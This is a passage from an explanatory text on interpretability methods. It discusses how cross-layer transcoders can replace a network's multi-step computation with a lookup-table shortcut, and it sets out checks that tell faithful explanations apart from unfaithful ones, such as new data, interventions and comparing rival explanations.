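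A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs, with enough pressure towards sparsity, reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly but never activated a feature in the second layer. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four input combinations that make the whole statement true, and wrote the intermediate values and the final result at the same time. Ordinary transcoders trained on the same network still represented the second step.

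Training favors the shortcut because the sparsity penalty depends mainly on how many features are active. Letting an active feature write to another layer adds little to the penalty. In the common version, a feature that writes equally to N layers incurs only √N times the penalty of one that writes to a single layer, whereas N separate features would incur N times the penalty.

Readers of the experiment raised several objections. One said it would be more convincing if the researchers showed an input on which the transcoder and the network disagree. For a hand-made shortcut, this is easy to do. The sum of the four terms

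ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3)

gives the correct i for all 16 inputs in one step. For a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 0, the network has e = 2 and i = 1, but the shortcut gives 0. The trained transcoder may use different weights, so this shows only that a shortcut can fail on new inputs.

The same reader cared about unfaithful circuits only if they lead to wrong predictions on new data. The researchers answered that two mechanisms can agree on all data and still differ, as repeated addition and long multiplication do. Both positions are defensible, but they call for different tests. Another reader asked whether the skipped step matters, since a single layer could compute the whole function. The step matters if the goal is to learn whether a model works through intermediate results or looks the answer up. A limitation the researchers raise themselves is harder to dismiss. Their network has only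 16 possible inputs, and a lookup table may not be feasible in a real language model.

The evidence from real models is suggestive. In GPT-2, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. The researchers also traced how Gemma 2, a Google model with two billion parameters, continues the text of a well-known software licence. The cross-layer version suggested pure memorisation, while the ordinary one suggested general grammar with a small correction for the memorised text. The researchers concede that nobody knows which account is right. One reader had tried a proposed remedy, penalising a feature separately for each layer it writes to, and saw little change in how active features were distributed.

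### Checks that separate the explanations

The easiest check is to run an explanation on a different kind of data. Its outputs should be compared with the original network's rather than with the correct answers, because a simplified copy can be more accurate than the network it is supposed to explain. One new data set is not enough, because the saturated bracket model passed every test but one, and the code models showed no gap on deeper nesting but a clear one on other languages. The best choice is data that should require whatever the simplification discarded, such as brackets nested deeper than any in the sample used to choose the main directions.

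Intervening on intermediate steps can distinguish between explanations that agree on every input. In the Boolean network, setting a = 1, b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1 makes e, h and i all equal 1. If a researcher then sets e to 0 before the second layer runs, i falls to 0. The cross-layer account, in which nothing passes from e to i, predicts that i will stay at 1. A similar test for a memorising feature changes one part of the repeated passage and checks whether the layer's whole response changes or only the portion that depends on the changed part.

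Intervention tests can also miss errors in an explanation. All 159 placements in the XOR network passed the test that Méloux and colleagues used, because it covered only the units and steps that each explanation named. A stricter test also intervenes on units that the explanation leaves out and requires the effect to be as small as the explanation implies.

It also helps to test at least two explanations on the same measurements. The clock formula's 75 per cent fit looked poor only when compared with the pizza formula's 99 per cent. The most useful measurements are those for which the explanations predict different results. For clock and pizza, these are measurements on numbers on nearly opposite sides of a circle. Because a single circuit score can rank the worse circuit higher, the comparison should use more than one score. If several explanations pass these tests, the analyst can report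 all of them. *Explanation Multiplicity* borrows this practice from earlier work on data analysis, which proposed publishing results for the full range of defensible choices instead of only the one the analyst happened to make.
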